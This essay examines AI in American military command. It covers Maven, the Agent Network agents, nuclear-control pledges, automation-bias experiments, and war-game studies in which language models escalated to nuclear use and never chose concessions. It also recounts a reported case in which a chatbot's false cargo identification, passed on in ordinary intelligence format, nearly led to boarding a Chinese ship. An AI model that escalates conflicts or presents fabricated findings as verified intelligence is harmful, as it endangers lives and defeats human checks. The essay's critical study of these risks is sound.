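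The distinction between prediction and judgment may also blur. An article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that this will happen as commanders come to depend on machine analysis. Software that ranks plans has to give some weight to casualties, speed and the risk of escalation, and choosing those weights is a judgment, even if a programmer made it years earlier. That judgment could affect many commanders at once. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the possibility that an army whose commanders all consult AI would end up centralizing command "within an imperfect model".

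In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command depends on abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most likely explanation. Machine learning works by induction, generalizing from past examples. Hunter and Bowen consider the two so different that more data or computing power cannot close the gap, whether in small tactical decisions or in strategy.

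Hunter and Bowen's argument was about "narrow" AI. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* dismisses general AI in a note as science fiction with no research program that could lead to it. Later language models routinely propose explanations for incomplete evidence, so the claim that AI cannot do so in principle is hard to maintain. Hunter and Bowen's caution is easier to defend on whether these models can do it well against an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

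If Hunter and Bowen are right that machines cannot judge intent or context, the case for Klare's concern is stronger. He made the same argument, and his scenarios require only that a military trust the software, even if that trust is misplaced. Hunter and Bowen think many defense leaders already hold a false view of what AI can do.

Yves Smith objects at Naked Capitalism that troops need leadership to give them discipline and a reason to fight. Smith also doubts that software would have predicted the Soviet victory at Stalingrad, which depended on how much cold and suffering the Red Army and its civilian supporters could bear. Klare's list of what the Pentagon meant to automate runs from battle planning to logistics but omits leadership, and his essays don't address this. The objection weakens his prediction that commanders will become "superfluous", but it does not make escalation less likely.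 Software that underestimates an enemy's endurance might wrongly predict that an attack would end the war quickly, and so recommend one.

### What JADC2 became

All these arguments depend partly on what the Pentagon has bought. JADC2, now called CJADC2, is still a goal rather than a built system. GAO's page on its 2025 audit lists all three recommendations as open, including one for a framework to guide spending. The auditors also found that excessive secrecy was blocking data sharing, and the officials they interviewed knew of no one working on a solution.

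Meanwhile, the Maven Smart System has taken over much of the role. Built by the software company Palantir, it grew out of Shanahan's Project Maven. It combines thousands of data streams, including imagery and video, on a digital map and helps staffs find targets and plan operations. By March 2026 the military used it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) covers the order.

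The Pentagon planned to spend about $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget line that includes Maven and asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond 'fragmented'* (2026) reports, citing budget documents, that officials want to bring command software together on "a single pane of glass". More than $1.5 billion of the request would widen access to Maven under a "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative", which a Pentagon spokesperson declined to explain. A common platform for every headquarters is much closer to Klare's single network, which looked fanciful in 2023, although Maven is a tool for staffs and has no authority of its own to start an attack.

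A person approves each target in Maven, but may spend little time on it. Ford cites reports that an operator can sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes. One press account he quotes describes operators going through the list saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether this means careless approval or better tools. Training offers little reassurance. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes instructors preparing a standard eight-hour package for operators because units were receiving the system so quickly.

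The newest project, Agent Network, goes beyond displays and target lists. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy issued in January 2026 by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The project develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision, for "battle management and decision support". The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, includes campaign planning in its description of the work, and the title of the launch announcement, Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, adds targeting. CDAO leads the project with several regional commands, including the one responsible for the Pacific.

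"Decision support" implies that a person chooses, but "battle management" is vaguer and could include an agent that moves sensors or assigns weapons by itself. The strategy's short description of the project does not require a person to approve an agent's work at any point. Four months earlier, Shanahan had warned that agents able to act without direct human intervention would pose "enormous risks" to nuclear operations, though he expected the military to adopt such agents.

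Accounts conflict on the nuclear uses of AI. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Kimball reports that in March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and was helping it interpret large streams of data. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, though work on the cybersecurity of nuclear networks continued. Klare went further than any of them, writing that AI was entering "every aspect" of NC3.

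The disagreement is partly about definitions. Shanahan counts monitoring the situation as one of the five functions of nuclear command, so AI that interprets data for Strategic Command may already be part of the system, although he thought AI had not entered it. None of these accounts describes software that can order a launch, and formally the American systems only advise human commanders. Hunter and Bowen would dispute even that for conventional war, since the notes to their interview with the podcast Angry Planet include the line "Targeting things is a command decision".

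### Promises of human control

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. Klare reports that many analysts think this wording leaves the military services too much leeway. The Texas National Security Review article is less critical of it, because the alternative, a promise to keep a human "in the loop", can mean even less. In the article's hypothetical example, a fully automated chain runs from satellite data to a confident recommendation on the president's desk. The president is in the loop but has only the information the machine supplied.

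A more basic limit of the directive, for Klare's purposes, is that it governs weapons, not programs that draft campaign plans or rank responses. Nuclear pledges address the problem more directly, but some protect only the final decision, while others also protect the information and advice behind it.

| Statement | What people are to control | Does it cover information and advice? |
|---|---|---|
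| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US law, 2024 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command systems that contain AI, which must not start a launch decision themselves | In general terms |
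| Russia, May 2026 | Human judgment is to have a "decisive role" | Unclear |
| United States, 2026 report on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |

The word "informing" would cover the job Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 if governments took it seriously, but nobody has defined how much of that work a person must do. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and credits Klare's research in his speech, says the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. He wants much more specific rules, including a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets and physical separation between warning software and launch systems.

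Scharre and Depp call China's agreement in 2024 a valuable first step. But it was nonbinding, and Ford regards it as "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. A stronger agreement would be difficult to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector would have to see the code a computer is running to tell what it does, and a government could disguise the code. The Texas National Security Review article concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be impossible to verify.

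All of these pledges concern nuclear weapons, so none governs the choice of conventional targets, where Ford sees the greater danger of escalation. Biden and Xi also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the readouts Kimball quotes, but that sets no rule about who decides. A promise to keep people involved in choosing conventional targets might change little, because an operator who approves a target every 45 seconds is already involved.

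## Evidence on whether machines escalate and people catch their errors

Klare's weaker claim is that machines shape the decisions people formally make. This influence is dangerous only if the software's errors or tendencies push toward escalation and the people reading its output fail to notice. Klare wrote in March 2026 that leading AI models favor escalation in war games. Several experiments test that claim, and an incident that same spring shows how people handled a real error.

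### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with five language models. In each simulation, one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from waiting to a full nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. No people played the same game, so the experiment could not show whether humans would have escalated less.

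*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, nontechnical safeguards to an earlier study's war game, and escalation fell substantially. The tendency to escalate therefore seems to depend a good deal on how people set the models up, which is reassuring only if those who deploy them use such safeguards.

In the most detailed experiment so far, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

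On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them in words, without numbers ranking their severity. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and disclosed this only to the side whose action had changed.

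The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates are high, but the first column seems to count any action at or above tactical use on Payne's scale, so it may include games in which a model only threatened a strategic strike. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both of its cases came from the accident rule, after it had chosen a lesser but still extreme step. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. Payne also found that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, but signaling includes alerts and posturing in which no weapon is fired.

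The lack of concessions is harder to explain away. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the game would end, not a limit on how long the model could think, so this result does not directly test Klare's argument about time compression. GPT-5.2 behaved like a leader about to lose for good, which is closer to Klare's 2020 scenario of a great power near defeat than to a commander with five minutes to judge a radar track. Payne adds that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could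 not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

Restraint was also a disadvantage in the game. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games because its restraint made escalation safe for the other models, which learned to exploit it. A model playing to win has a reason to escalate that a real government, with cities to lose, would weigh very differently.

Payne's players were all models. He calls their nuclear use remarkably high "by historical standards", but people may also do things in a game that they would never do in office, which makes history an awkward comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024, when they gave a fictional US–China crisis to language models and to 214 national security experts. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Their choices also depended heavily on how the scenario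 was framed, and they could not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent.

Klare's sentence summarizes this research fairly but is slightly too general. Models have repeatedly escalated in games, and they escalated more than people in the one direct comparison here. But the same model could be passive in one scenario and highly aggressive in another, and simple safeguards made a large difference.

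### From playing a president to planning an air battle

How a chatbot behaves when playing a head of state is weak evidence about the software the Pentagon uses to run battles, because the chatbot and the software do different jobs. Payne's models had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which were always an option. A program that matches guns to targets never faces that choice. A model told to play a leader may also be imitating leaders in its training data, including fictional ones. A staff would normally ask a model for several plans and pick one, instead of having it play a leader.

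The gap has narrowed since Klare wrote his two essays, because Agent Network is meant to help plan campaigns, and anyone planning a campaign against China has to think about escalation. An experiment closer to Klare's worry would give officers the same crisis with and without AI advice and test whether the advice changed their orders.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a wargame with human players and rules that represented the machines. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game, in which both sides had autonomous weapons during a conventional crisis in Asia. Players signaled resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Wong and her colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals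 that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

Of the evidence here, the game comes closest to testing a flash war, and it came out as Klare would expect. However, the designers had decided how the machines would behave, so the game is better evidence of what well-informed people fear than of what real systems would do. The systems also had permission to fire, which makes the game more relevant to Klare's strong claim than to the decision-support software that the Pentagon has mostly bought.

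In 2025, under its ABMS program, the Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials comparing AI-generated courses of action with those of human teams. The Air Force reported that in the second trial the software answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. One program's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and the Air Force thought minor adjustments would have raised this above 90 percent. In the third trial, 97 percent of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent for the human teams, who took about 19 minutes.

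These results count against Klare's view, since he expected machines to produce bad plans and mostly assumed humans would do better. But they come from the service that wants the software, and the 97 percent figure is for the best program, not the average. More important, "viable" here means that a plan would work tactically. Such a plan could send the right aircraft with the right weapons and still hit a radar that Beijing regards as part of its nuclear forces, a risk the published figures do not measure.

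The trials also show how hard checking could become. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No staff could read them all, so the software would have to rank them, and a commander would see only the top few. Even if nearly all of those were workable, whether they included any cautious plans would depend on the ranking.

### Experiments on automation bias

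Klare had only a forecast to support his view that hurried commanders will endorse whatever the software recommends, but there is now experimental evidence.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

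This is more complicated than Klare's account. Some people rely on the machine too much and others too little, and training can apparently change how much they rely on it. The riskiest group may be officers who have had a short course and some successful practice, which fairly describes many new users of Maven after their eight-hour training package.

The participants were members of the public, however, and soldiers might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people at West Point. It describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The West Point group was less susceptible to the bias and had a more accurate view of what AI could do. The paper concludes that a military's desire to adopt AI need not lead it to use flawed systems.

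That is good evidence against the idea that officers will approve anything a screen shows them. It is weaker evidence about how they would act in a war, when tired operators may be approving targets in quick succession. *What is Human in Judgment?* also acknowledges that automation bias is only one source of risk. If senior leaders decide to field a bad system, or to use one without proper checks, the organization is at fault rather than the operator's psychology.

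### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring, during the American war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.

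With further help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it to others in the military. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when somebody looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had produced the identification and that it was wrong. Commanders called off the operation. Schuler and Ynet credit officials with the discovery, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command.

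CNN relied on four unnamed people who knew of the episode. According to The Jerusalem Post, two of them described the boarding party and the other two described the aircraft. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how bad the mistake was. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

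Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Searches found no later Pentagon statement confirming or denying the account.

### How the incident compares with Klare's scenarios

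If CNN's account is right, the closest match is Klare's 2023 scenario of a command system that hallucinates an enemy attack.

| Step | Klare's hallucinated attack | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| The error | The command system reports an imminent attack that is not real | A chatbot mistakes a ship's cargo for nuclear weapons components |
| How it arises | Inside an automated command system | In reply to an analyst's question |
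| Who acts on it | The command system | Military personnel who have received what looks like a normal report |
| The check | None | People re-examine the intelligence before the boarding |
| The result | War | People call off the operation, and no fighting follows |

The incident partly resembles the scenario. Software produced a false and alarming reading about a nuclear danger, the target was Chinese, and forces moved before anyone had checked properly. But no automated command system gave an order. The incident almost exactly matches the version of the scenario in which people stay in charge, so it supports Klare's weaker claim much more than his strong one. According to Ynet, CNN drew a similar lesson and saw the immediate danger in people acting on false information rather than in AI going out of control.

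The haste also differed from the kind Klare describes, in which people have five minutes to respond to an incoming missile. A cargo ship is slow, so the military had time to check the report before launching aircraft, but it apparently did so only afterward. Limits on hypersonic missiles would not have helped, and neither would Klare's tripwires, because people were already making the decisions.

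A label disclosing the use of AI might have led readers to check the report more closely. Automation bias experiments normally test people who know that a machine is advising them. The personnel preparing to board the ship seem to have had no sign of this, because the second use of AI had made the chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence work. The disclosure rule that Shanahan proposed for nuclear assessments would not have covered a report about a ship, but a similar rule would have required such a label.

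The military had no common procedure that would have forced a check. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, called for putting leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military personnel. The lack of a common standard is an organizational failure, which the West Point study distinguishes from an operator's bias.

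The statement that the episode "almost started a war" is one person's judgment. Boarding a Chinese ship on a false pretext would have been a serious provocation, but Beijing might have responded only with a protest. Several more steps, each involving people, would also have had to follow before the episode led to the bombing of China that Klare imagined.

The last-minute discovery is little reassurance, because errors that people catch are only part of the record. Four days after the CNN story, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. In their letter, they cited the ship and a second case, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data for an American strike in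 Minab, Iran, that was not called off in time. The senators gave no further details of either case, and IANS noted that their statement did not independently establish the failures. They also asked the investigators to find out whether other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed.
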